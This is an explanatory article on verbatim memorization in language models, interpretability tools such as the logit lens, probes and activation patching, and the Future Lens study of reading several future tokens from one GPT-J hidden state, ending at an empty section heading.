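# Memorized phrases in language models and what a single hidden state encodes of them

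## What are hidden states, and when is a phrase memorized?

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and computes a probability for every candidate for the next piece. Developers train these models on enormous collections of text, some of which the models can then reproduce word for word, such as software licences, the openings of famous novels and occasionally people's personal details. They write even these passages one piece at a time. Interpretability researchers, who study the internal computations of neural networks, at first examined this kind of recall for a single predicted word. In *Future Lens*, Pal, Sun and colleagues (2023) studied phrases instead, asking how much of the coming text one internal vector already encodes before the model has written any of it.

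### Tokens, layers and hidden states

Language models read text as tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. GPT-J-6B, the open model that Pal and colleagues studied, has a vocabulary of 50,400 tokens. It looks up each input token in a table to get a vector of 4,096 numbers, then passes these vectors through 28 layers, each of which updates every vector. The vector at one token position after one layer is a hidden state. After the last layer, the output matrix turns the hidden state into 50,400 scores, one per token in the vocabulary, and a formula called the softmax converts the scores into probabilities.

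A layer changes a hidden state by adding to it. One addition comes from attention, which brings in information from other positions, and another from a small network that works on each position separately. In these models, a position can draw only on itself and earlier positions, so only the last token's hidden states can draw on the whole prompt. The model produces the next token from the state at that last position, as *Causal Tongue-Tie* (2026) explains in a short primer on the architecture.

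To generate more than one token, a program runs the model in a loop, as *The Token Not Taken* (2026) describes. The model computes probabilities for the next token, a decoding rule selects one, the program appends it to the text, and the model runs again. Greedy decoding always selects the most probable token, so the same prompt gives the same continuation every time, as long as the weights and the numerical environment stay fixed.

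Pal and colleagues explain their method with the prompt "Madison Square Garden is located in", which the model continues with "New York City". If each word counts as one token, as it does in their account, the prompt has six positions, and a model with 28 layers produces 168 hidden states. The model computes all of them before it writes "New". It computes the states at "Garden" without access to "is located in", so they may hold facts about the arena but cannot reflect that the sentence calls for a place. The states at "in" can reflect both. The output matrix computes scores from the last of these states, and "New" gets the highest score.

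The model then computes 28 further states at the position of "New". The older states stay as they were, since nothing in them can depend on a later token. The last state at "New" yields "York", and another round yields "City". The distance from a hidden state's position to a predicted token is the offset: seen from "in", "New" is at offset 1, "York" at offset 2 and "City" at offset 3. (Pal and colleagues count from zero, so their N=1 is offset 2.)

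At offset 1, the state at "in" has to yield "New", because the model has no other state to produce it from. The model could produce "York" in two ways. The state at "in" may already encode it, or the layers at "New" may compute it by attending back to "Madison Square Garden". Both give the same output, so you can't tell from the output which happened.

### Extraction, and why it is not proof

The usual test of memorization uses only the model's output. Researchers give the model the first k tokens of a sequence from its training data and have it continue by greedy decoding. If the next k tokens match the original exactly, the sequence is called extractable and the prompt is called its trigger. Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro (2026), in *Fewer Heads, Fewer Memories*, used k = 16 to catch short spans, and k = 32 and 50 because earlier extraction studies had used them. *Don't Forget! Decomposing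 the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models* (2026) uses k = 32 on Pythia, a family of open models with documented training data. It separates extractable sequences whose continuation occurs more than five times in that data from rarer ones.

This measure misses some memorized text. A model may store a passage in its weights that no known method can extract, and *SoK* (Hartmann, Suri and colleagues, 2023), a survey of the subject, concludes that extractability inherently underestimates memorization. Greedy decoding adds to the undercount because it can miss a continuation that is very probable as a whole if another token is slightly likelier at one step. According to *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026), this is why methods that allow for sampling find passages that greedy extraction does not.

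It also counts text that the model never stored. Some sequences have only one sensible continuation, such as a run of rising numbers or a repeating phrase. *Recite, Reconstruct, Recollect* (2024) describes how a model can learn the template and rebuild such a sequence perfectly, even if it never appeared in training. High confidence doesn't show that the model stored a sequence. Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro measured the gap between the two highest token scores, which in Pythia-2.8B averaged 8.79 on extractable sequences and 2.01 on others. But a counting sequence would presumably produce a wide gap too, and they left the comparison with equally predictable text to future work.

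The strict test therefore compares the model with one that never saw the text. *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models* (2021) makes this a definition. Let A be the training procedure, and let M(f, x) measure how well a model f performs on a text x. Then

mem(x) = E[M(A(S), x)] − E[M(A(S′), x)]

where S stands for training sets that contain x, S′ for training sets that do not, and E for the average over many such sets. A large difference means that the model does well on x because x was in its data. A counting sequence scores high in both terms and ends up near zero.

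Training many models to classify one passage takes a lot of compute, so most studies use approximations. Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, trained models of up to 2.8 billion parameters and collected 50-token sequences that a model could complete from the first 25 tokens. They deleted every exact copy of these sequences from the data and trained again from scratch. The new models still completed about 40% of them. When the filter also removed partial matches, the figure fell to about 1%, which suggests that near-duplicates and shorter overlapping pieces were the main reason. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025), which repeats the exact-copy version of the experiment with OLMo-2-1B, notes that many of the memorized documents were licences and other boilerplate, and such text tends to circulate in slightly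 different versions. An earlier checkpoint of the same model can stand in for the model that never saw the text, and using one takes less compute. However, researchers at the Stanford AI Lab found a checkpoint that already produced a sequence it had not yet been trained on.

One can also hold the model fixed and vary the text. In *Extractable Memorization from First Principles*, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) took 5,000 Wikipedia passages from before the training cutoff of OLMo 2 32B and 5,000 comparable ones from after it. Given 50 tokens of a passage, the model reproduced the next 10 exactly for 7.54% of the older passages and about 1.84% of the newer ones, which it should not have been able to memorize. Predictability alone can therefore account for roughly a quarter of what looked like extraction. With 50-token continuations, the rates were 0.74% and 0.04%, and the second figure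 came from a single passage that turned out to have been in the training data.

Cooper and colleagues object to the conclusion, which they attribute to Liu and colleagues among others, that extraction is unreliable evidence of memorization. They argue that a model that has seen a near-duplicate has seen the text. The fall from 40% to 1% in Liu and colleagues' experiment supports this view, at least for sequences of 50 tokens. For short phrases, extraction may still be unreliable evidence. "New York City" is three tokens long, and GPT-J could have learned the arena's location from many differently worded sentences. Pal and colleagues drew their test material from the Pile, GPT-J's training corpus, at places where the model predicts the next token correctly, but they did not require the passages to be extractable. Their experiments therefore bear on how a model predicts text in general, and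 the findings may not apply to passages it has stored word for word.

### Tools for looking inside

The simplest tool is the logit lens ("logits" are the scores before the softmax), which applies the output matrix directly to a hidden state from a middle layer, skipping the remaining layers. The lens needs no training, and it works to the extent that the middle layers already use the same coordinates as the last one. It gives a provisional ranking for the next token but no separate ranking for the token after that.

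A linear probe can be trained to predict the token at any offset from a hidden state's position. Researchers collect many hidden states h, record which token came, say, two places later, and fit a matrix W and a vector b so that softmax(Wh + b) predicts it. The language model does not change. However, the probe may learn the answers itself instead of reading them from h. For GPT-J, a probe over the full vocabulary has more than 200 million weights, enough to store which words tend to follow which. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) describes a common safeguard, the control task, in which researchers give each word type a random label and train a second probe on those labels. If the second probe does well, probes of this kind can succeed by memorizing word identities, so a high score on the real task is weaker evidence of what h encodes.

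Activation patching replaces a hidden state in one run with a hidden state from another. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) gives the example of saving an internal vector from a run on "The Louvre is in", overwriting the corresponding vector in a run on "The Colosseum is in", and checking whether the answer moves from "Rome" towards "Paris". If it does, the vector carries something that distinguishes the two landmarks, and the later computation uses it. The experiment gives no information about what the two prompts have in common, such as their language.

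Researchers can score a phrase of several tokens using greedy decoding or teacher forcing. Under greedy decoding, the model continues from its own output, so one wrong token can spoil the rest. Under teacher forcing, the researcher supplies the correct earlier tokens at every step, whatever the model would have written. The researcher then scores "City" with "New York" already in place, and a model hardly needs a hidden state from the Madison Square Garden prompt to predict it. Pal and colleagues train their most accurate method with teacher forcing, which affects how to interpret its results at later offsets.

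### Four meanings of "encodes"

Researchers who write that a hidden state "encodes" a phrase may mean any of four things. The phrase is decodable from the state if a separately trained reader, such as a probe, can recover it. The state is causally sufficient for the phrase if moving it into an unrelated context makes the model produce the phrase. Pal and colleagues test this by transplanting the state at "in" into a run on a prompt such as "Please, tell me something about" and checking whether the model produces "New York City". The model causally uses the information if replacing it in the original run changes what the model writes next. Capacity is the most text that any vector of a given size could make the model reproduce, whether or not such vectors arise in normal use.

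A hidden state can contain decodable information that the model doesn't use. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) had models complete rhyming couplets. In the largest models of three families, probes could recover the second line's rhyme from the hidden state at the line break before it. Ma and Rui then replaced that state with one from a couplet with a different rhyme. In Gemma-3-27B, up to 63% of the second lines switched to the new rhyme. In Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B almost none did, although replacing the state at the rhyme word did redirect them. *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) reports a starker case. In one task, when the model answered incorrectly, a probe on the final layer still recovered the right answer 73.9% of the time, 37 times the chance rate.

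The reverse also happens, though the evidence comes from image models. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) finds that in networks that count objects, some middle-layer states influence the count even though a linear probe can barely read the count from them. A linear probe may therefore fail only because the information is in a form that a linear map cannot pick up.

A component can also be sufficient for an output that does not depend on it, as Heimersheim and Nanda show with toy circuits. Suppose that either of two components can produce an output alone. Restoring one in a corrupted run brings the output back, so each is sufficient. Corrupting one in a clean run changes nothing, because the other still produces the output. The same may be true of "York". The state at "in" might produce it in a different context, while in the original run the layers at "New" would recover it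 from "Madison Square Garden" whatever the state at "in" held. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) therefore treats a successful patch as evidence of one sufficient way to control a behaviour, not of the only mechanism behind it.

An output may need two inputs together. In Heimersheim and Nanda's imagined circuit for "Nobel Peace Prize", an attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron turns the combination into "Prize". Corrupting the copy makes "Prize" disappear, so the model uses the copy. But inserting the copy alone into a run on random words does not produce "Prize", because "Peace" is missing. A transplant can also fail if the state contains the coming tokens too faintly for an arbitrary new prompt to produce them. Pal and colleagues allow for this possibility by also training a prompt to bring them out. A phrase can thus be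 decodable from a state that would not be enough to produce it in any ordinary context.

A vector can have a large capacity even when none of the other three claims holds. In *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again* (2025), researchers adjusted one input vector until a frozen model reproduced a given text from it, for texts of up to 1,568 tokens. They found the vector through this search, not by giving the model an ordinary prompt. *Progressive Cramming* (2026) attributes the result to how easily such a vector can steer the model through its attention, rather than to a dense representation of the text's meaning. This capacity is therefore not evidence that the state at "in" holds even "York". But if a transplanted state makes the model write a three-token phrase, vectors of that size have capacity for at least those three tokens.

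## What did studies of single-token recall find?

A year before *Future Lens*, Haviv, Cohen and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Transformer Memorization Recall Through Idioms*, traced how a model arrives at the last word of a memorized phrase. They chose English idioms as prompts because a correct answer would itself be good evidence of memory, without the need for the training data or a second model that had never seen the text.

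### Idioms as a test of recall

Haviv and colleagues split each idiom into a prompt (every word but the last) and a target (the last word). An idiom is a fair test if the target is the only correct ending, whatever text surrounds the prompt, and if other endings become acceptable when any part of the prompt is missing or different.

"Crying over spilt" meets both criteria. General knowledge of English would also allow "water", "wine" or "juice" as the next word, and only the idiom specifies "milk". The fragments "crying over" and "over spilt" don't point to "milk" on their own. "It's raining cats and" fails the second criterion, because a model could guess "dogs" from "cats" without having seen the idiom.

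The researchers collected idioms from three existing datasets and an English-teaching website, then applied three filters. They dropped idioms of fewer than four words, since a prompt like "break a" has many endings besides "leg". They gave four language models short fragments of each prompt and dropped the idiom if at least three models could predict the target from a fragment. Finally, they dropped idioms whose target was too close in meaning to a word in the prompt. The filters removed 55.7% of the collection, mostly for length, and left 814 idioms.

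GPT-2 medium, which has 345 million parameters, predicted the last word of 364 of the idioms (44.7%), and GPT-2 large predicted 392 (48.2%). Haviv and colleagues also tested BERT, which fills in a blank using the text on both sides, by putting a blank and a full stop after the prompt. BERT-base got 230 right (28.3%) and BERT-large 305 (37.5%). The researchers counted an idiom as memorized by a model if the model got it right, but they acknowledge that a model may have stored an idiom and still miss its last word.

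### The two phases

Haviv and colleagues applied the logit lens at every layer to see where the token that the model finally predicts emerges. They recorded that token's probability and its rank among all tokens by probability, with 0 for the top token. They averaged each measure separately over the memorized idioms, the idioms that the model got wrong, and Wikipedia snippets of similar length.

For memorized idioms, the rank falls from the thousands to near zero in the early layers, while the probability hardly changes. Haviv and colleagues call this phase candidate promotion. In GPT-2 large, which has 36 layers, it lasts until about layer 20, and the probability stays below 0.1 throughout. In the second phase, confidence boosting, the probability climbs steeply to a final average above 0.6. For the other two sets, the probability ends at about 0.2, and the phases are much harder to tell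 apart. Haviv and colleagues took these results to suggest that models store and retrieve memorized information in their early layers.

Individual idioms varied more than the averages show. When the researchers sorted GPT-2 medium's memorized idioms into seven clusters, every cluster showed the late rise in probability. But in one cluster, which held 55% of the idioms, the target already ranked fairly near the top at the start, so it had less far to rise in the promotion phase.

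The comparison also doesn't separate memory from confidence, because the memorized idioms are the ones the model got right, and models tend to be more confident when they are right. Haviv and colleagues trained a classifier to separate memorized from non-memorized idioms, with chance at 50%. It was 84.6% accurate when given GPT-2 medium's probabilities at every layer and 79.5% accurate when given only the final probability. For GPT-2 large, the figures were 84.0% and 83.3%. Most of the difference between the two groups therefore shows in the output. A better control would be predictions that are just as confident but not memorized.

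The researchers also tested the phases by intervening in GPT-2 medium. The feed-forward network in each layer (the small network that works on each position separately) adds a weighted sum of 4,096 fixed vectors to the hidden state:

FFN(h) = m₁v₁ + m₂v₂ + … + m₄₀₉₆v₄₀₉₆

The weights m depend on the hidden state h. For 100 memorized idioms, Haviv and colleagues set some of these weights to zero in up to three consecutive layers at a time, removing either the ten largest contributions in each layer or all the others. Removing all but the ten largest contributions from the first layer changed the prediction for every idiom. The effect dropped steeply over the first ten layers. In the upper layers, the predicted token rarely changed, although its probability could still fall by up to 33%.

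This fits the idea that early layers select the token and later layers raise its probability. But removing most of an early layer's feed-forward output would presumably disrupt almost any prediction. All 100 test items were memorized idioms, so the experiment can't show whether these layers matter more for memorized text than for other text.

Haviv and colleagues then ran GPT-2 medium on 17,855 factual statements that end in the answer, such as "The native language of Jean Marais is French". The 786 that the model completed correctly counted as memorized. These went through the same two phases, except that the average probability fell from 0.62 to 0.21 in the last two layers. The researchers suspected that many statements had several good endings, so they checked 100 by hand. For 82 of them, the model's top five candidates included more than one correct continuation. Most of the statements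 therefore fail the first criterion, and completing one is weaker evidence of recall than completing an idiom.

All of these results concern the prediction of one token, so if the tokenizer splits an idiom's last word, only the first token of that word counts. If "molehill" were split into "mole" and "hill", for example, predicting "mole" after "make a mountain out of a" would count as correct. The prompt also includes every word of the idiom except the last, so the test doesn't show whether the model could have produced "spilt milk" from "crying over".

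### Later work on the two phases

Kim, Shin and colleagues (2025), in *Memorization or Reasoning?*, gave the last-word test to newer models, using a new collection of idioms in six languages. On the English idioms, GPT-4o passed 67%, DeepSeek-V3 71%, Qwen2.5-32B 74% and Aya-Expanse-32B 80%. These rates are not comparable with GPT-2's because the scoring rules were looser. Qwen and Aya passed if the target's first token was among their five most likely predictions, and GPT-4o and DeepSeek passed if any of five attempts began with that token. Kim and colleagues did not track the predictions across layers.

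Chen, Han and Miyao (2026), in *A Comparative Analysis of LLM Memorization at Statistical and Internal Levels*, tracked the probability of the next token across the layers of open models from six families, with up to 32 billion parameters. They used ordinary training text instead of idioms and counted a sequence as memorized if the model, given 32 tokens, reproduced the next 32. The probability rose slowly in the early layers and jumped in the later ones for both memorized and unmemorized text, so they conclude that the late jump is mainly a general feature of how models produce output. In the later layers, however, memorized tokens had a much higher probability than unmemorized ones, often by more than 0.5.

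This revises the account of confidence boosting but does not settle the question of candidate promotion, because Chen and colleagues report probabilities, not ranks. They still suspect that the early layers have a special role. When they added random noise at the first layer, later layers partly undid the damage, but less so for memorized sequences. They hypothesize that early layers prepare the memorized content and later layers turn it into output probabilities.

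Evidence from training partly supports an early-layer account. *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models* finds that Pythia models learn memorized text largely in their lower layers and mostly in the feed-forward networks, although the influences are spread across the whole model. In *Anatomy of an Idiom*, Gomes (2025) finds that Gemma 2-2B has formed the figurative meaning of "a piece of cake" by layer 4. But Gomes studied how the model represents an idiom after processing all of it, rather than how it predicts the last word.

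Menta, Agrawal and Agarwal (2025) found evidence for the opposite in *Analyzing Memorization in Large Language Models through the Lens of Model Attribution*. They disabled attention in one layer at a time, so each position in that layer could use information only from itself. In GPT-Neo-1.3B, doing this in the last quarter of the layers greatly reduced verbatim recall but hardly affected performance on general benchmarks. They conclude that attention in the deeper layers is mainly responsible for memorization, though the effect was weaker in larger models. Disabling attention in early layers also ended nearly all recall, but the model stopped producing coherent text, so this result is little evidence of where the memorized text is.

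The two findings may be compatible. Haviv and colleagues removed feed-forward contributions and scored one token, while Menta and colleagues removed attention and scored continuations of 32 or 50 tokens, counting any error as failure. As a hypothetical example, an intervention might lower the chance of getting each token right from 99% to 95%. If errors are independent, the share of exact 50-token matches would fall from about 61% to 8%, while accuracy on a single token would fall by only four percentage points.

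The logit lens can also misread early layers, so in *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2025) used the tuned lens, which first applies a linear map trained separately for each layer. At the first layer of Pythia-6.9B, more than 75% of the top-ranked tokens were among the ten most common in English Wikipedia, and about 80% of those guesses had changed by the last layer. Some of the fall in rank that Haviv and colleagues observed may therefore reflect hidden states becoming readable to the output matrix rather than retrieval. Repeating their idiom experiment with a tuned lens would help settle this.

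### Why a phrase is harder than a token

A model assigns a probability to a phrase one token at a time. If c is the prompt "Madison Square Garden is located in", then

P(New York City | c) = P(New | c) × P(York | c, New) × P(City | c, New, York)

and in general the probability of a phrase w₁ … wₙ is the product of the terms P(wᵢ | c, w₁ … wᵢ₋₁). Only the first term depends on the prompt alone. Every later term also depends on tokens that are already in the text, and these can be enough to predict the next one. "York" is a good guess after "New" even for a model that has never encountered the arena.

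An example with invented numbers shows how much this matters. Suppose the model gives "New" a probability of 0.60, then "York" 0.95 and "City" 0.50. The phrase then has a probability of 0.60 × 0.95 × 0.50 = 0.285. Suppose the model gives "York" only 0.80 after an unrelated prompt, such as "She had never been to New". If mentioning the arena raised the probability of only the first token, the phrase would still have a probability of 0.60 × 0.80 × 0.50 = 0.24. Greedy decoding would produce the same text in both cases, because "York" is the most likely token in each. For "York", only the difference between 0.80 and 0.95 depends on the arena, and that difference may come from the layers at "New" rather than the state at "in".

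Gupta and colleagues' measurements on facts of this kind, including "The Statue of Liberty is located in", show the same ambiguity. For three-token answers in Pythia-6.9B, the first token reached the top rank at around layer 27 on average, the second at around layer 20 and the third at around layer 12. The later tokens may need fewer layers because the model has already worked out the whole answer, or because each written token makes the next one easy to predict. Gupta and colleagues note that later tokens are easier to predict given the first, but also suggest that the first may be hard because the model has to anticipate the rest.

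Their counts of correct predictions support the second explanation. For two-token answers, Pythia-6.9B predicted the first token correctly on 353 prompts and the second on 2,085. Given this gap, the correct first token was almost certainly already in the context when the model predicted the second. If so, the model could complete many answers even though it had failed to predict their first token.

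Something similar happens with longer memorized text. *Understanding Verbatim Memorization in LLMs Through Circuit Discovery* (Lasy, Knees and Woltran, 2025) used 4,047 Wikipedia passages that GPT-Neo-125M could reproduce exactly, and shortened the prompts until the model departed from the original. When the next token of the original was then added to the prompt, the model predicted the following token correctly 97% of the time. One passage has a full stop after "is a Polish weightlifter", where the model would have written "who". Given the full stop, the model correctly predicts "He", which is how almost any short biography would continue.

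Lasy and colleagues also searched for small sets of internal connections that account for starting a memorized passage and for continuing it. Disrupting the set for starting also cut the model's accuracy at continuing from 97% to about 12%. The sets for continuing did not explain well how the model starts. This suggests that starting a passage takes more than continuing one, though the model is very small and the results depended heavily on how the researchers disrupted the connections. *Guess or Recall?* (2025) finds that for one class of memorized text, the important attention in the top layers goes to the few tokens just before the one being predicted. *Demystifying Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models* (2024) finds that some tokens of a memorized passage do not depend on the trigger at all.

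To test whether the state at "in" holds "York", researchers need prompts whose continuations share a first token but differ in the second. For example, "The Superdome is located in" should also yield "New", but then "Orleans". Lasy and colleagues included a related control in their data by pairing prompts that lead into a memorized passage with similar, unmemorized prompts that lead to the same next token.

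Once "New" follows both prompts, one can replace the state at "in" in the arena run with the state at "in" from the Superdome run. If the model then writes "Orleans", it was using information about the second token from that state. If it still writes "York", it may be relying on "New" or attending back to the arena's name. Putting "New" after an unrelated prompt shows how strongly the word alone predicts "York".

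A reader trained on the state at "in", as in *Future Lens*, predicts before "New" appears in the text, but it can still use the same regularity. In the invented example, the model's probability for "York" at offset 2 is 0.60 × 0.95 = 0.57, assuming that no other first token leads to it. A reader that decoded only "New" from the state, and had learned in training that "York" follows it 80% of the time, would reach 0.60 × 0.80 = 0.48. Researchers can measure how much the next token alone contributes by training a second reader on only the model's next-token prediction. The Superdome prompt is a stricter check, because a reader that decoded only "New" would predict "York" there too. The check works best with landmarks absent from the reader's training data, since otherwise the reader could have learned which city goes with which building.

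## Can several coming tokens be read from one hidden state?

Pal and colleagues describe *Future Lens* as extending Haviv and colleagues' idiom study from single tokens to phrases. In *Opening AI's Black Box*, an interview with Koyena Pal and her adviser David Bau on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, Pal recalled that the project began with memorized text. She had noticed that a model given a few tokens from a software licence could reproduce the next 11 or 20 exactly. This led her to ask whether a single hidden state already contains shorter phrases such as "New York City", which people treat as one unit. The published study covers all kinds of text. It measures how well four methods can use the hidden state at a prompt's last token to predict what GPT-J will write at offsets 1 to 4.

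### The four readers

Each reader starts from h, the hidden state at the last token of the prompt after a given layer. In the Madison Square Garden example, h is the state at "in", and a good reader should recover "York" and "City" from it as well as "New".

The vocabulary map is a linear probe g that scores every token in GPT-J's vocabulary:

softmax(g(h)) ≈ GPT-J's probabilities for the token at a chosen offset

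Pal and colleagues trained a separate map for each combination of the 28 layers and four offsets, for a total of 112 maps with about 206 million weights each.

The hidden-state map is a linear map f that predicts another hidden state. GPT-J computes its probabilities for "York" from the final-layer state at "New", so the map tries to produce that state from h, and GPT-J's own output step D then turns the result into probabilities:

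f(h) ≈ final-layer state at "New", and D(f(h)) ≈ GPT-J's probabilities for "York"

Each of these maps has about 17 million weights, because it doesn't have to learn the vocabulary.

The fixed prompt involves no training. The researchers run GPT-J on an unrelated prompt c, overwrite the state at its last token with h at the same layer that h came from, and let the remaining layers run. They tried four prompts, including "Hello! Could you please tell me more about" and "The multi-tokens present here are". If GPT-J continues such a prompt with "New York City", the phrase must have come from h in some form. With G for GPT-J and c[h] for the prompt after the replacement, the predictions are:

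- offset 1: G(c[h]), which should give "New"
- offset 2: G(c[h] + "New"), which should give "York"
- offset 3: G(c[h] + "New York"), which should give "City"

The learned prompt works in the same way, except that c now consists of ten vectors of 4,096 numbers that need not correspond to any words. Training adjusts these vectors to minimize

KL(ŷ ; y)

where y is GPT-J's probability distribution in the original context, ŷ is its distribution when h sits in the learned prompt, and KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far apart the two are. GPT-J's weights stay frozen, so training changes only 40,960 numbers for each layer. Pal and her co-authors tried to translate the result back into words and got gibberish. They trained the prompts in their main results for offset 2 alone. These also did well at offsets 3 and 4, whereas prompts trained for other offsets did poorly at offset 2.

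### The test and its results

Pal and colleagues sampled 100,000 positions from the Pile to train the linear maps, and used 10,000 of them to train the learned prompts. They tested all four readers on another 1,000 positions, with an average of 535 tokens of preceding text. They kept only training and test positions where GPT-J predicted the next token correctly. The test text is therefore easier to predict than the Pile as a whole, and any working reader should score close to 100% at offset 1, which Pal and colleagues called a sanity check.

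A reader's prediction counts as correct if its top token is also GPT-J's top token in the original context. A second measure, surprisal, is the negative log of the probability GPT-J gives to the reader's top token. Low surprisal means even the reader's mistakes are plausible continuations. The table gives Pal and colleagues' results for each reader at its best layer.

| Reader | Measure | Offset 1 | Offset 2 | Offset 3 | Offset 4 |
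|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned prompt | Accuracy (%) | 97.0 | 48.4 | 43.7 | 46.9 |
| Fixed prompt | Accuracy (%) | 97.0 | 20.8 | 30.0 | 36.5 |
| Hidden-state map | Accuracy (%) | 98.0 | 29.2 | 19.0 | 15.8 |
| Vocabulary map | Accuracy (%) | 85.7 | 27.5 | 19.4 | 14.7 |
| Learned prompt | Surprisal | 0.6 | 4.5 | 4.4 | 3.9 |
| Fixed prompt | Surprisal | 0.6 | 8.8 | 6.5 | 5.7 |
| Hidden-state map | Surprisal | 0.8 | 14.1 | 13.2 | 13.1 |
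| Vocabulary map | Surprisal | 0.9 | 15.3 | 14.4 | 14.2 |

The main result is that the learned prompt scored 48.4% at offset 2. Pal and colleagues compared this with a bigram baseline, which predicts each token from the one before it using counts of token pairs in 900,000 documents from the Pile. The baseline scored 20.1%. With 1,000 test positions, the sampling error on these scores is about three percentage points, which is too small to explain the gap.

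These accuracies are for single tokens. A four-token continuation is correct only if every token is, so the share of complete matches can't exceed 43.7%, the lowest accuracy in the learned prompt's row. If errors at different offsets were independent, the share would be about 10%. It is probably higher, because a passage that is easy at one offset tends to be easy at the next.

Accuracy also rose sharply with GPT-J's confidence in its next-token prediction. At offset 2, the learned prompt was right 26% of the time when that confidence was below 30%, 57% when it was between 30% and 60%, 77% between 60% and 90%, and 95% above 90%. Pal and colleagues suggest that users can trust the method's readings when the model is confident. But highly predictable text, such as a standard file header, would produce the same pattern even if h contributed little, because a reader could guess most of it from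 the nearest words.

The learned prompt scored lower on names of several tokens, such as "New York City", than it did overall. Its scores on these names were 44%, 42% and 37% at offsets 2, 3 and 4, which is slightly below its overall figures at offsets 2 and 3 and about ten points below at offset 4. The researchers conclude that information about later tokens is common and not confined to long names. The result also doesn't support the idea that a hidden state is especially good at holding familiar phrases as units.

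Pal and colleagues broke down the offset-2 results by the last token of the prompt. The learned prompt did best after long tokens (52.1%) and after lowercase tokens that begin with a space (51.9%), which are usually whole words or the beginnings of words. After capitalized tokens without a leading space, it scored 23.3%, below the vocabulary map (29.2%) and the hidden-state map (26.3%), although the paper says it beat the linear maps for every type of token. Only about 24 test positions (2.4%) fall into this group, so this exception may be noise.

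### Predicting "York" with "New" already in place

Pal and colleagues score the two prompt methods with teacher forcing, so these methods receive "New" before they predict "York". The linear maps get only the hidden state h. In the interview with The Cognitive Revolution, Pal described supplying the correct earlier tokens at offsets 3 and 4, but the paper's equations show this starting at offset 2.

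The fixed prompt's accuracy rises from 20.8% to 30.0% and then 36.5% as it predicts further ahead, even though it uses the same h at every offset. The linear maps, which get no extra tokens, lose almost half their accuracy over the same distance. The fixed prompt's improvement can hardly come from h, so it presumably comes from the supplied tokens. For the same reason, the learned prompt's steady scores are not evidence that h encodes the token at offset 4 as well as it encodes the one at offset 2.

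Pal and colleagues report that the learned prompt was on average 24.8% more accurate than the best baseline method. That figure fits the table if the baselines are the two linear maps. The learned prompt leads the better of them by 19.2, 24.3 and 31.1 percentage points at offsets 2, 3 and 4, an average of 24.9. This lead grows with distance, as expected if each supplied token widened it. The learned prompt's lead over the fixed prompt, which gets the same tokens, shrinks from 27.6 points to 13.7 and then 10.4.

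Even the 27.6 points at offset 2 may not all come from better reading of h. The learned prompt had 10,000 training examples and the fixed prompt had none. Training could have made GPT-J better at continuing Pile text from the supplied token alone, whatever state the researchers moved in. After the fixed prompt, "Hello! Could you please tell me more about", GPT-J is unlikely to continue with a line of code or a legal clause. Training a second ten-vector prompt the same way but without moving h would separate the two effects.

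The study has no baseline of this kind beyond offset 2. Pal said that the counterparts for offsets 3 and 4 would be trigrams and 4-grams, which predict from the previous two and three tokens, but that the tables were too large for the team to compute. Her pairing of n-grams with offsets implies that the bigram predicts "York" from "New". A trigram would be a fairer baseline even at offset 2, because the state at "in" will usually encode some information about the word "in", so a learned prompt that has h and "New" can predict from "in New". Running GPT-J on only the last two or three tokens would take little compute and could replace the large tables.

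The linear maps provide cleaner evidence, though of a smaller effect. At offset 2 they reached 27.5% and 29.2% without access to "New". The bigram reached only 20.1%, although it had access to that token if it works as Pal's pairing implies. This suggests that h contains useful information about the second token beyond the identity of the first. It is unclear how much of that information goes beyond the last few words of the prompt.

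There is much less evidence that a hidden state is causally sufficient for the second token. The fixed prompt tests this directly, because it moves h into an ordinary sentence that nobody has tuned to bring out its content. It scores 20.8%, hardly better than counting pairs of tokens. Bau was not surprised, and compared the procedure to sticking probes at random into someone's brain and hoping for the smell of bananas. He said that the team had tried several prompts and reported the best. The 48.4% is therefore mainly evidence that a reader trained for the purpose can often recover the second token from h when it also has the first.

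The learned prompt has about 5,000 times fewer trainable parameters than the vocabulary map, so it has much less room to memorize answers of its own. But it works through GPT-J, whose six billion weights already store many phrases. Bau interprets h as a pointer, a compact vector that the model has to look up in its weights before it can produce "Back to the Future", rather than a word-by-word encoding of the title. On this view, the learned prompt works well because it triggers the lookup, and the linear maps fail because they have no access to the stored phrase.

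### "Marty McFly from"

Bau's example comes from a visualization that Pal and colleagues made with the learned prompt. They ran GPT-J on "Marty McFly from", which names the hero of the film *Back to the Future*, and read four tokens from the hidden state at every position after every layer. They used the prompt trained for the best layer on every layer, so some readings at other layers may be poor because the prompt doesn't fit them.

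At "from", the early layers yield mostly places, including Oklahoma, Austria and Australia. The word "movie" first appears around layer 7, as the second token after "Australia". The reading is 'Boston movie "Back' at layer 13 and "movie Back to the" at layer 17. Between layers 17 and 23, six of the seven readings contain "Back to the" after "movie" or a year. Only layer 25 yields the complete title, "Back to the Future". The readings at layers 26 and 28 also begin with "Back" but continue differently.

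Pal, Sun and colleagues (2023) conclude on their project's web page, *Anticipating Subsequent Tokens from a Single Hidden State*, that the model encodes the entire phrase at certain layers. Parts of the example support this. At layer 17, the tool reads "Back" after "movie", and neither "movie" nor a general-purpose prompt would lead GPT-J to this particular film. The readings at layers 26 and 28 suggest that "Back" alone was not enough for GPT-J to finish the title in the learned prompt. The state at layer 25 must therefore have helped produce "to the Future".

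But the state at "from" may not have contributed those words. One position earlier, at "Fly", the readings from layer 10 to layer 24 all contain "Marty McFly", the name GPT-J has just processed. Since GPT-J is not about to repeat the name, the tool is recovering who the text is about, and the state at "from" may carry much the same information. If it carries little more than "Marty McFly, from a film", GPT-J could retrieve the title while producing the reading, and Bau's pointer would lead to a character rather than a phrase.

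### The peak in the middle layers

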